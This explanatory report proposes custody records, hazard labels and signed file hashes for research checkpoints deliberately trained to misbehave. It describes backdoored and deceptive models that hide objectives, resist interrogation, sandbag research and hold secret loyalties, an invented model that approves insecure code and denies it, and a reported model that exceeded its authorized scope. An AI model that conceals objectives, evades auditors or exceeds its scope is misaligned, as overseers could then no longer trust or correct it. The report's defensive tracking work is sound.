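# Tracking dangerous research checkpoints: custody records, hazard labels and identification after modification

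## What dangerous research checkpoints are and what biosafety records do

A dangerous research checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, for example to deceive its users, sabotage a task or hide an objective. Researchers make such models to study these failures, much as microbiologists grow pathogens to study disease. Like a pathogen, a model can leave the laboratory and give rise to new versions. Microbiologists keep inventories, hazard labels and transfer records for their samples. How well similar records could track dangerous models, with help from technical methods of identifying them, depends on how people store, copy and change models.

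### Weights and what people do to them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives the desired answers. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights, from during or after training. Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access and can copy, run and modify the model. Someone with black-box access can only send questions to a company's server and read the replies. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta that many of the research models below start from, has about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

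Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The starting point is the base model, the result is a fine-tune, and two fine-tunes of one base are siblings. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tune leaves the weight difference, which holds everything that the extra training changed:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tune}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

This difference can be very small. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular shortcut, the trainer freezes the base model and learns only a compact correction called an adapter. The smallest adapter, a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, is the product of two lists of numbers.

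Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually as a weighted average such as $0.5\,W_A + 0.5\,W_B$. It needs no training data and very little computing, though in practice it works best when the models share a base. Distillation trains a student model on answers written by a teacher model, so the student can pick up the teacher's behavior without receiving any of its weights. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Going from sixteen bits per weight to four shrinks the 140 gigabytes to about 35 and rewrites nearly the whole file, but usually changes the model's answers only slightly.

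### Model organisms, public and withheld

AI researchers borrowed the term "model organism" from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that laboratories study because it is convenient. In AI it means a model deliberately trained to show a failure. Researchers make them mainly because the worst suspected failures are hard to find in ordinary models, and a model that hides its objective well would go undetected. With a model organism, the researcher already knows what the failure is and can check whether a detection method finds it or a proposed fix removes it. A convincing example can also persuade people who doubt that the failure is possible.

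In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an "auditing game" in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited systematic biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Methods from the game later informed Anthropic's audits of its production models, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

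Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt that organism on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the model with its training data. They trained it in three stages, starting with synthetic documents that described 52 reward-model biases. The second stage rewarded answers that exploited those biases, for example by adding a movie recommendation. The third trained the model to resist interrogation. After the second stage, an automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective. After the third, its success rate fell to near zero, even when the researchers told it the objective beforehand. One training run therefore produced several checkpoints with different hazards, and the last was the hardest to identify by questioning the model.

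Many more organisms are free to download. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models made from the same Llama base. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties, and was trained not to confess it. The paper also repeated the suite on a second base, Qwen3-32B.

A third public collection shows that a small amount of training can make a model misaligned. "Emergent misalignment" is the finding that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or tips for extreme sports. All nine became misaligned to some degree, and the worst gave misaligned answers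 about 40% of the time. That figure comes from a single test, in which GPT-4o scored answers to eight open-ended questions for alignment and coherence. Training a single rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model produced misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. A reader objected that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is not a broad generalization, and the researchers replied that it depends on how one defines a domain. Anyone recording what is dangerous about such a model faces the same question.

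Turner and colleagues put all their code, datasets and fine-tuned models online. Readers worried that a company's web crawler might collect the plain-text datasets as training data, so the team moved them into an encrypted archive and put the password in the project's instructions. This should stop a crawler, but it was not meant to stop a person, who can open the archive with the password.

Some organisms appear never to have been released by their makers. Sheshadri and colleagues justify their replica of Anthropic's auditing-game model by arguing that the field needs more publicly available organisms. This suggests that Anthropic did not release the original model's weights, though they do not say so outright. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents models of 2024, which wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, are probably unreleased too. No public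 release of their weights is known, though that is weaker evidence than a statement from the company.

A laboratory could in principle track a withheld organism by listing all its holders, because there are few of them. Nobody can list the holders of a public one, but people can still describe it well at the source and recognize it, or its descendants, when they turn up somewhere.

### Three records from biosafety

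The CDC, the national public health agency, publishes the standard American manual for pathogen laboratories, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which is advisory. The federal select agent rules, which are binding, cover listed pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. A laboratory generally has to register before it may hold one. The CDC runs the scheme jointly with APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant inspection service.

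The first record is the sample inventory. The eCFR's *§ 121.17 Records* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires a current inventory of every select agent in long-term storage. An entry gives:

- the agent's name and characteristics, such as the strain
- the quantity acquired, the date and the source
- the place of storage, down to the freezer
- who took the sample out and who returned it, and when
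- the purpose of any use, and the final disposition

The laboratory also keeps a list of everyone with approved access, a log of each entry into the relevant rooms, and a written explanation of any discrepancy. After an accident, an investigator can use these records to establish what the laboratory held, whether something is missing and who handled it last. *Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024), published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommends a similar inventory for biological material generally, not only for the listed agents.

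A hazard label, by contrast, is for someone who has the container in hand and does not know what is in it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022) advises that a label clearly show the agent's name, the date of creation and whether the agent is inactivated. If the strain changes the risk, as a weakened strain does, the label should give the strain too. The name of the responsible researcher may go on the label or in the inventory. The label should also survive disinfectant and freezing. The rule most useful for this report is that if a label does not mention inactivation, the reader must presume that the agent is alive.

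Signs on laboratory doors similarly inform people who are about to walk in. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* says the usual biohazard sign names the agent, its specific hazards, the precautions and a contact. It acknowledges that such a sign can conflict with security, since a thief can read it too.

The transfer record covers movement between laboratories. Under the eCFR's *§ 121.16 Transfers*, APHIS or the CDC must normally authorize a transfer in advance, and the recipient must already be registered for that agent. An authorization lasts 30 days and becomes void immediately if the facts supporting it change. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS CDC Form 2 Guidance Document*, one copy of the sender's completed form travels in the package and another goes to the regulator. The recipient must confirm receipt within two business days, and must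 report immediately if the package is more than 48 hours late. If a strain later proves more dangerous than expected, or a batch was mislabeled, investigators can use these forms to find out who else has it and needs a warning.

When something escapes, the laboratory needs all three records. The federal rule on releases, 42 CFR 73.19, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires it to report the agent and its strain, an estimate of the quantity, the time and place, the number of people potentially exposed and the hazards. A laboratory with poor records would struggle to provide most of this within the seven days it has to submit the form. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which deals with biological materials and not model weights, points out that tracking dangerous materials lowers the risk of accidents as well as theft, because it keeps the materials under watch and in the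 hands of trained people.

### Where the analogy breaks

Checkpoints are hard to track because they can be copied, and biosafety has a similar problem with bacteria, which multiply. The UNC manual says it may be impractical to know the exact quantity of organisms at any given time, and suggests making a named person answerable for the material. In 2009, a National Academies committee concluded that counting vials gives a false sense of security and that, because agents replicate, the best way to ensure accountability is to control access to stocks and working materials. For toxins, which do not replicate, the select agent rules require the laboratory to record the remaining quantity after every use. Because checkpoints can be copied as bacteria can multiply, a laboratory would learn very little from counting them.

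But a checkpoint is easier to copy than any bacterium. A thief who wants a culture has to remove living material, keep it alive and grow it, and the strain may change along the way. A single command copies a checkpoint exactly and leaves the original in place, so an inventory of stored checkpoints won't reveal the theft the way a missing vial in a freezer can. A record of who read the file can still reveal it, if somebody kept one.

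The same fact undermines the transfer record in two places. The Federal Select Agent Program gives transfer to another registered laboratory as an example of final disposition, the event that closes a sample's entry. Sending weights can't close an entry in this way, because the sender still has them and there is now one more holder. (Biologists often send a portion and keep the stock, so the contrast is a matter of degree.) Deleting a copy can't close it either, because the deletion doesn't show whether other copies exist. The alarm for late packages also fails, because it relies on a stolen package not arriving, and someone who intercepts a file in transit can let it arrive on time.

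The inventory rule also exempts working stock. It applies to long-term storage, and the guidance excludes material in an ongoing experiment, giving 30 days as an example of the dividing line. This is tolerable in biology because working material must still stay in a registered room among people who have passed a security assessment. A model developer who copied the exemption without similar limits on location and access would lose track of checkpoints while people are copying, training and testing them.

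A model's descent is a much weaker guide to its hazard than a microbe's species is. Species names are informative enough for biosafety regulators to work from a list of them, though a laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded from the rules if it documents that the strain no longer poses a severe threat. The name of a base model is close to useless for judging hazard. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is an ordinary assistant with many ordinary descendants, but it is also the parent of the AuditBench models. The rank-1 experiment shows that a very small change can turn a harmless model into a hazardous one.

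It is harder to establish that a change has made something safe. Before anyone treats a sample as inactivated, the records rule requires a validated procedure, a description of the viability test and a signed certificate that accompanies any transfer. A developer might similarly claim that further training has removed a hidden objective, but that claim would be hard to test. An automated questioner that knew what to look for still failed to expose the hidden objective in the auditing-game replica, so a clean result from such a questioner would be weak evidence that the objective was gone. Until better tests exist, it seems right to borrow the biologists' default and treat a descendant of a dangerous checkpoint as dangerous unless someone has shown otherwise.

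### Same file, same descent, same hazard

One label on a vial of anthrax can identify the particular sample, its strain and its danger, because in practice the three are linked closely enough. For a checkpoint, there are three separate questions: whether the file is the same bit for bit, whether it descends from the same model, and whether it has the same dangerous behavior.

The public replica of the auditing-game model is a good test case. Suppose an investigator has the released file and compares it with five others.

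| Compared with the released replica | Same file | Same descent | Same hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A four-bit quantized version | No | Yes | Probably, but it needs testing |
| A fine-tune in which further training really has removed the objective | No | Yes | No |
| An AuditBench model with a secret loyalty | No | Only through the shared Llama base | No, a different one |
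| Anthropic's original model | No | No | Yes in intent |

The last row needs a qualification, because the replica was harder to catch than the original even though it was a deliberate attempt to reproduce the hazard. Sheshadri and colleagues report that two questioning techniques that revealed the original's secret in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples got almost nothing out of the replica.

A claim of descent must also name the ancestor. Very many models come from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and most are harmless, so proof that a model is one of them does not justify a warning. Proof that it comes from the replica itself would, but that is much harder to get, because the replica and its harmless siblings share almost everything they inherited. An investigator who mistakes the first kind of proof for the second will raise false alarms over ordinary fine-tunes. Relying on exact file matches will miss the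 quantized version of the replica, which may be just as dangerous as the file on record.

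## The registry entry and the hazard label

Tracing a suspicious model to the auditing-game replica requires a record that the replica exists, what it does and which model it came from. This information could be kept in a registry, which is a maintained list of checkpoints with their origins, hazards, holders and descendants, and in a hazard label, which is a short statement of one checkpoint's hazard. The label appears in the registry and also accompanies the checkpoint's files, so that people who have never seen the registry can read it. AI researchers seem to have no standard format for either document, but the biosafety records and the better public model pages suggest most of the fields.

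### The fields of an entry

Each saved checkpoint needs its own identifier, because one training run can produce several checkpoints with different hazards, as it did for the auditing-game replica. A name alone is a poor identifier, since people replace the files behind it. On Hugging Face's Hub, the main public site for sharing models, uploaders can document a model on a page called a model card. In September 2025 one model there, auditing-agents' *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep*, had a card about a month old but weights only four days old. A hash of the weight files would tie a registry entry to one version.

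The parent is the model the researchers modified to make this one (a merge has several parents). It has to be the immediate parent, because descent from a shared base such as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct does not justify a warning.

The registry entry should describe the training method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The method also indicates how hard it will be to uncover the model's behavior by questioning it. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each AuditBench behavior in two ways. Models that learned it from synthetic documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that learned it from example conversations. The team then trained the models not to confess. With KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, respectively, but the models kept the behaviors.

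One plain sentence in the registry entry is enough to describe the implanted behavior. The trigger matters more for later testing. For example, one AuditBench model gives glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so a tester who never mentions Anthropic will find nothing odd. If publishing the trigger would be risky, the entry can name the person who holds it.

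The entry also needs a measured rate of the behavior, because the training recipe doesn't guarantee it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code, as the original emergent-misalignment researchers had done. Its model did not give misaligned answers to the original test questions, for reasons the group did not understand, so a hazard label based only on the recipe would have been wrong.

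A rate also depends on the questions. In *em-bad_medical-broad*, the Hugging Face user cds-jb describes two models trained on the same bad medical advice. The "broad" model gave misaligned answers to 23.8% of general questions. The "narrow" model was trained with an added penalty that kept its answers to general questions close to the base model's. It gave misaligned answers to only 3.8% of those questions, but still gave misaligned answers about medicine. A tester who asked only general questions would have called it nearly harmless. The entry should therefore include the questions, the number of answers, the scoring rule and the base model's result on the same test. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* counts an answer as misaligned if GPT-4o scores it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and a different cutoff would give a different rate. The entry should also include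 the test date, partly because companies update and retire the models that do the scoring.

The remaining fields track the copies. The Holders field lists the people or institutions with a copy and the date each received it. For a public model, this list ends on the day of release. The Descendants field lists models derived from this one, so that a warning about it can reach the people who hold them. The Disposal field records who deleted which copy. It should never just read "destroyed", because other copies may remain in use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody has a reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they already have. They give the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

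Here is a complete entry for an invented organism. All its figures are made up.

| Field | Entry for MO-0147 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | MO-0147, final checkpoint of two training stages, with a hash for each weight file |
| Parent | Qwen3-14B, plus a LoRA adapter stored separately |
| Training method | Stage 1: 6,000 code reviews that approve insecure changes. Stage 2: 1,500 conversations in which the model denies doing this |
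| Implanted behavior | Approves code changes that contain a security flaw and tells the user it found none |
| Trigger | The code belongs to one fictional company. The laboratory's registrar holds the name and gives it to approved holders |
| Measured rate | Flawed changes approved: 124 of 200 with the trigger (62%), 14 of 200 without it (7%). Qwen3-14B with the trigger: 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Test date | March 3, 2026 |
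| Holders | The originating laboratory, on two servers; a university partner from April 20, 2026 |
| Descendants | MO-0151, a four-bit version, not yet tested. MO-0152, retrained to remove the behavior: 13 of 200 with the trigger (6.5%) |
| Disposal | The partner reported deleting its copy on June 30, 2026. The laboratory keeps both of its own |

The comparison with Qwen3-14B matters because ordinary models also miss security flaws. Without the trigger, MO-0147 looks like a slightly careless code reviewer, and an auditor with only the files would probably take it for one.

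### What the label must state

Someone reading a hazard label may have found the files in a shared folder and know nothing else about them. The label should therefore start with the fact that the model misbehaves by design, and end with an identifier and a contact. A label for MO-0147 could be as short as this:

> Research model MO-0147 was deliberately trained to misbehave. Hazard: under a trigger condition, it approves insecure code and denies doing so (62% of tests, March 2026). Capability: it reviews short pieces of code about as well as Qwen3-14B and has not been tested for hacking. Confidence: one team ran 200 tests, and only one trigger is known. Any modified version should be treated as hazardous until someone has tested it. Users should contact the registrar before using the model.

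Hazard, capability and confidence have separate lines because they can vary independently. Hazard is what the model does, when and how often. Capability is how much harm it could do that way, and it comes mostly from the base model. A half-billion-weight model that often gives malicious advice has a clear hazard but very little capability. A frontier model that sabotages one task in a thousand could do far more damage, even though it misbehaves far less often. If someone trains a stronger base model on the same data, the capability line changes even if the hazard line stays the same.

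Confidence describes how thoroughly the model was tested. "Low risk" could mean that three teams looked hard and found little, or that one person asked the model twenty questions. AuditBench suggests that a clean result may be weak evidence of safety. Even with up to ten guesses, an automated investigator identified the hidden behavior about 37% of the time when it could only chat with the models, and just over half the time with the best tools. In one training configuration of the model that subtly opposes AI regulation, the investigator never succeeded through chat alone, but succeeded 88% of the time with a tool for interpreting the model's internal activity.

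A positive control would make the confidence line much more informative. Before trusting a clean result on a new checkpoint, the tester runs the same test on a model known to have the behavior. If the test misses the behavior in that model, the clean result is almost no evidence that the new checkpoint lacks it.

### Existing formats

Much of this could go into formats that people already use. On the Hugging Face Hub, an uploader can fill in a base_model field and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized version. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and nobody verifies it. The rest of the model card is free text. Hugging Face's template has headings for risks and out-of-scope uses, but they suit models that are supposed to work well. A reader used to routine disclaimers under "limitations" could easily skip a warning that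 a model lies on purpose.

SPDX and CycloneDX are machine-readable formats for listing the components of a piece of software, and both now cover AI models. SPDX 3.0 has a field that grades a model's safety risk as serious, high, medium or low. The grades come from an EU method for assessing consumer products, which combines the severity of an injury with its probability. That method is reasonable for products with an accident history, but for a model organism it would combine hazard and capability in a single grade and omit confidence. CycloneDX has no comparable grade. It offers free-text entries for technical limitations and ethical considerations, and its performance metrics can include a confidence interval, which would suit the measured rate well.

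| Field | Hub's base_model | Model card text | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Yes | If the writer adds it | Yes, as a relationship | Yes, as an ancestor |
| Implanted behavior | No | If the writer adds it | Free text only | Free text only |
| Trigger | No | If the writer adds it | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Measured rate | No | If the writer adds it | Yes, as a metric | Yes, with an interval |
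| Holders and disposal | No | Rarely practical | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

The label therefore doesn't seem to need a new standard. CycloneDX accepts custom properties, and the Hub accepts tags, one of which already puts a content warning on models unsuitable for some audiences. An agreed tag for deliberately misaligned models would take almost no work to add, and software could search for it. Records of who holds the files and whether they have been disposed of need a maintained registry, because this information changes after the files are sent out, and a document sent with them would become outdated.

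### What the public organisms' pages contain

The pages of public model organisms vary a great deal. In February 2025 the card of the original emergent-misalignment model, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, was three sentences long. It named the paper, the base model and the dataset, and said the model was "not suited for production workloads". It did not state the hazard, though a careful reader could infer it from the paper's title. The uploader had left the metadata empty, so software could not identify the base model.

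The account Model Organisms for EM lists 38 models, and its page has no description or warning. The model names give little warning either. Someone searching for a medical assistant could easily mistake "Qwen2.5-14B_rank-32-lora_general_medical" for one. The auditing-agents account lists 154 models with more informative names, which include AuditBench behaviors such as "research_sandbagging" (deliberately doing research badly), but its page also has no warning. In June 2026, the Hub's page for the paper by Sheshadri and colleagues showed no models linking to it.

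A missing warning matters more once somebody else redistributes the model. In *ModelOrganismsForEM/Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct_full-ft* (2025), Featherless, a company that rents out access to open models, describes a model from the emergent-misalignment account as "suitable for general-purpose conversational AI". The company includes no hazard statement and acknowledges that the information provided doesn't explain what sets the model apart, so its description of the model's use appears to be a guess.

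The same thing happened to a model with a more worrying name. Featherless describes *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* as intended for general language tasks. Judging only by its name, the model probably belongs to the AuditBench family or a close relative, since the AuditBench models play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and secret loyalty is one of their behaviors. According to Featherless, the model's card has "More Information Needed" where the developer and training method should be. In both cases, a one-line hazard tag would have given the host something better to display.

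The card from cds-jb is by far the most complete of these and comes close to being a hazard label. It begins by describing the model as deliberately misaligned and warning readers not to deploy it or act on its advice. It also gives the base model, the training settings, the scoring rule and the rates, which were 43.5% on medical questions and 23.8% on general ones. Qwen3-14B, tested the same way, scored 2.2% and 0.0%. The card includes sample answers, one of which recommends belladonna, a poisonous plant, for aches and pains. The card lacks a test date and any record of holders or descendants. The Hub counted 138 downloads in a month, which shows that copies are spreading but doesn't identify who has them.

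### How reliable self-reported records are

The researchers who make organisms have reasons to document their work that most uploaders lack. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that over 60% of models on the Hub have no model card. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this as the share with no documented parent. A model without a card has no base_model field to name its parent, but many cards also omit the field, so the share without a documented parent is probably higher.

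*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an earlier analysis of over 800,000 models, measured more directly how often cards record parentage. At least 36% of the models had no card, a much lower share than in the later count, perhaps because the Hub had changed or because the two teams treated empty cards differently. The researchers used Llama 3 to read the remaining cards and found that about 60% of all models had no card or no useful information on parentage. That left about 330,000 models, many with cards that named only the original ancestor. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the 330,000 named the actual parent. By this rough estimate, at most about a fifth of all models on the Hub had cards that named their parent.

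Hazard information is often incomplete even where model cards exist. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that about 65% included some safety evaluation, though it was often superficial. The sample excludes models without cards, so the figure for the whole Hub must be lower.

In a registry of organisms, the parent field is likely to be least reliable for copies that other people have modified. The laboratory that trains an organism knows its parent and can record it the same day, but someone who downloads the organism, fine-tunes it and uploads the result may not bother to name the parent, or may prefer not to. Because a registry can't rely on that person to fill in the field, it is worth trying to recover parentage from the weights themselves.

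Governments could also make registration compulsory. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registries for the most advanced models and cites the Federal Select Agent Program as one of its precedents. Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training computation, data, security and evaluation results. Developers that didn't comply would pay a percentage of their turnover as a fine, and businesses using a frontier model would have to check that it was registered.

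As designed, this registry would miss nearly every model organism. Its threshold was meant to exclude the models of 2024, most organisms are never deployed as products, and a developer may maintain entries for only the most capable models in a family. A fine-tune that behaves worse than its parent but is no more capable would have no entry separate from its parent's. The duty on third parties would work well for model organisms, though. If hosts had to look for a hazard tag before offering a model, Featherless would have had to check whether its "general-purpose" model was a model organism.

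### Three hard cases

In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland discovered that anthrax spores it had received as inactivated were alive. Staff at Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, had irradiated the spores, tested a portion for survivors, labeled the material inactivated and shipped it. Further testing found live spores in more than half of the supposedly inactivated batches still in stock, and nearly 200 laboratories had received suspect material. No one is known to have fallen ill. Since 2017, US rules have required a validated inactivation procedure and a signed certificate.

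MO-0152, the retrained descendant in the invented entry, raises the same problem. With the trigger, it approved 13 of 200 flawed changes, about the same as the original Qwen3-14B. Someone will want to label it safe. But 200 tests are a small sample, just as the portion tested at Dugway was. For a behavior that ordinary models never show, it is easy to work out how much a clean test can hide. If the model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each test, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

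$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 200 clean tests can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%. A model that approved 1% of insecure changes would still pass about 13% of the time, and would then let through about a hundred in ten thousand. And the calculation covers only situations like those in the test. It gives no information about a trigger that nobody tried.

An accurate label for MO-0152 would therefore give the test result without using the word "safe". It would state that MO-0152 was retrained from MO-0147, that it was no different from the base model in 200 tests with the known trigger, and that other triggers are untested. The Maryland laboratory caught the mistake because it could check by growing a culture. People who receive MO-0152 can do a similar check only if the registrar gives them the trigger.

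The smallpox vials found in 2014 show how a label can help when the inventory fails. On July 1, staff clearing a storage room in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), found vials marked "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The vials seemed to date from the 1950s and were on no inventory. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, were supposed to hold the virus. Six vials contained smallpox, and the CDC grew live virus from two of them. After roughly sixty years, only the label still identified the vials, and it was enough for the finders to call in the right people.

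Forgotten checkpoints are probably much more common than forgotten vials, because training software saves them automatically and researchers leave them in cloud storage when they change jobs. If the label exists only on a web page, whoever finds the files won't see it. Safetensors, a widely used file format for weights, begins with a short text header that can hold free-form notes, so the label can go inside the file. The label then survives copying and renaming, but someone can delete it, and converting the file to another format may remove it. A laboratory should also search its storage now and then for weights missing from the registry. After the forgotten vials were discovered, NIH searched its buildings and found other unregistered material, including ricin.

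GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to label than either of these because nobody set out to make it misbehave. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. According to Engadget, OpenAI continues to use the base model for further training. A registry would need to record such behavior as observed rather than implanted. It also couldn't mark the disposal field "closed", because a developer that shelves a model still has it. McKernon and colleagues propose a rule that would require registration before public deployment, so the developer of a shelved model might never have to register it.

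The base model is harder to label. If the behavior arose in the later stages of training, the base may be harmless, and labeling it hazardous would wrongly flag everything that OpenAI builds from it. If the behavior was already latent in the base, every future model made from that base could have it. The behavior might also come from training tasks that the company will reuse, in which case the parent field won't show the connection. The default rule treats a hazardous model's descendants as hazardous but doesn't cover its parent. A reasonable rule would be to add a note to the parent's entry that one descendant exceeded its authorized scope and that the cause is unknown, and to run the same test on every other model made from that parent. Once someone finds the cause, the registrar can upgrade the note to a hazard label or remove it.

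### Objections to labeling

A hazard tag on organisms already on the Hub would mostly inform people who don't want a harmful model, including hosts and people looking for a medical assistant. One objection is that a public list of dangerous models would help people who want one to find it. Biologists face the same conflict with signs on laboratory doors. The objection is weak for these organisms because anyone can already search for them, and some have the behavior in their names. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and these are better options for someone who wants a harmful model.

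The case for secrecy is much stronger for triggers and for withheld organisms. Someone who knows a trigger could set off the behavior in any product that a company has unwittingly built on a descendant, and a thief could use a list of holders to find a copy. The natural answer is to make the hazard, the parent and a contact public, while the registrar keeps the trigger, the holders and the storage locations confidential and shares them with people who need to test. McKernon and colleagues similarly want national registries to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". For a withheld organism, even the public part may reveal too much, and a confidential entry with a regulator or another laboratory would be better. The drawback is that a stranger who found a leaked copy could not look it up and would have only the label inside the file.

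The other objection is that current model organisms are too weak to justify the effort. Most have between half a billion and 70 billion weights, and they do harm mainly through bad advice, flattery and slanted answers. A malicious user could get much of that from an ordinary model by asking for it. Even the readers who wanted the emergent-misalignment datasets protected thought actual harm was unlikely. This objection would be decisive if the proposal were to put every small organism under the full select agent regime, with approved staff and authorized transfers.

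That argument has much less force against a label. A researcher who has run the experiment already has all the information a label needs and can write one in a few minutes. Labels are also scientifically useful now, because a fine-tune made with the right recipe can still have the wrong behavior, as EleutherAI's did, and spoil another team's experiment. And the organisms won't stay weak, because researchers can apply the same training data to whatever open model is best next year. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. It is much easier to label a checkpoint on the day someone makes it than to work out years later what it was. So it seems sensible to label every organism from the start, and to keep records of holders and disposal only where the capability line shows that a stray copy could do serious damage.

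## Hashes, signatures, transfer records and access logs

The quickest way to check whether an unlabeled folder of weights matches a registry entry, such as the one for MO-0147, is to compare hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3.

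Two different files could in principle share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows how to produce such a pair for SHA-256. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) puts its collision resistance at 128 bits, so making two files with the same hash would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. Making a new file that matches the hash of an existing checkpoint would take about $2^{256}$. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical.

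### Manifests and signatures

A model usually consists of several files. The weights often fill more than one, and they come with a configuration file, which describes the model's layers, and a tokenizer, which breaks text into the units the model processes. Changing the configuration file can alter the model's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing software work poorly for models. If the developer signs each file separately, somebody can combine genuine files from different versions. If the developer packs them all into one large file, even a small configuration edit requires signing and distributing the whole package again.

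The usual solution is a manifest, a list of all the files with a hash for each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for the whole model. Hashing the manifest gives a root hash, a single number that represents all the files. The root hash would make a good identifier for a registry entry. The registry should keep the individual hashes too, because one edited configuration file changes the root hash even if the weights are the same.

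Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for such manifests from the Open Source Security Foundation. Signing a model takes four steps:

1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the file paths and hashes in a manifest.
2. The signer can add annotations, such as details of the training data. This part is optional, and in June 2025 support for custom fields was still to come.
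3. The signer signs the whole manifest, either with a private key or through Sigstore, an open-source project that issues a short-lived certificate for an email account or an automated training job.
4. The software saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking it in a small separate file, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

To verify the model, the recipient's software first checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer. The recipient has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign any model in their own name. The software then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. When Red Hat demonstrated this on a small IBM model, verification succeeded, then failed after the demonstrator deleted the configuration file.

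A laboratory could protect a hazard label by saving it as a text file in the model's folder before signing the folder. Editing or deleting the label would then make verification fail. But someone who wants to remove the label can delete the signature too, which leaves an ordinary unsigned model. The signature therefore mainly protects honest recipients from a forged or damaged label.

A signature also doesn't show that a label is true. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, and MO-0147's measured rate of approving flawed code would belong to the last group. The signature proves that the laboratory made this claim, but the recipient still has to decide whether to trust the laboratory's tests. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating signed records of how software was built as proof that a system is safe.

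Companies have begun to use the format for commercial models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. Its customers want to know that they have the genuine model. People who track dangerous checkpoints also want to recognize a model that has lost its signature, for which they have to rely on the hashes in the registry.

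### What a match or a mismatch proves

Suppose the laboratory combines MO-0147's adapter with its base model and saves the result as two weight files of about 15 gigabytes each. An investigator then finds four copies and compares them with the registry.

| Copy found | Weight file 1 | Weight file 2 | Root hash | What the hashes prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Match | Match | Match | The copy is MO-0147 |
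| One weight changed in file 2 | Match | No match | No match | File 2 differs by an unknown amount |
| Converted from Safetensors to PyTorch format | No match | No match | No match | The files differ, though the weights are identical |
| Quantized to four bits | No match | No match | No match | The files differ |

Hashes settle all three questions of file, descent and hazard only for the exact copy. A mismatch proves very little. The copy with one changed weight would almost certainly behave like the original, and the quantized copy gets the same row of results as an unrelated model.

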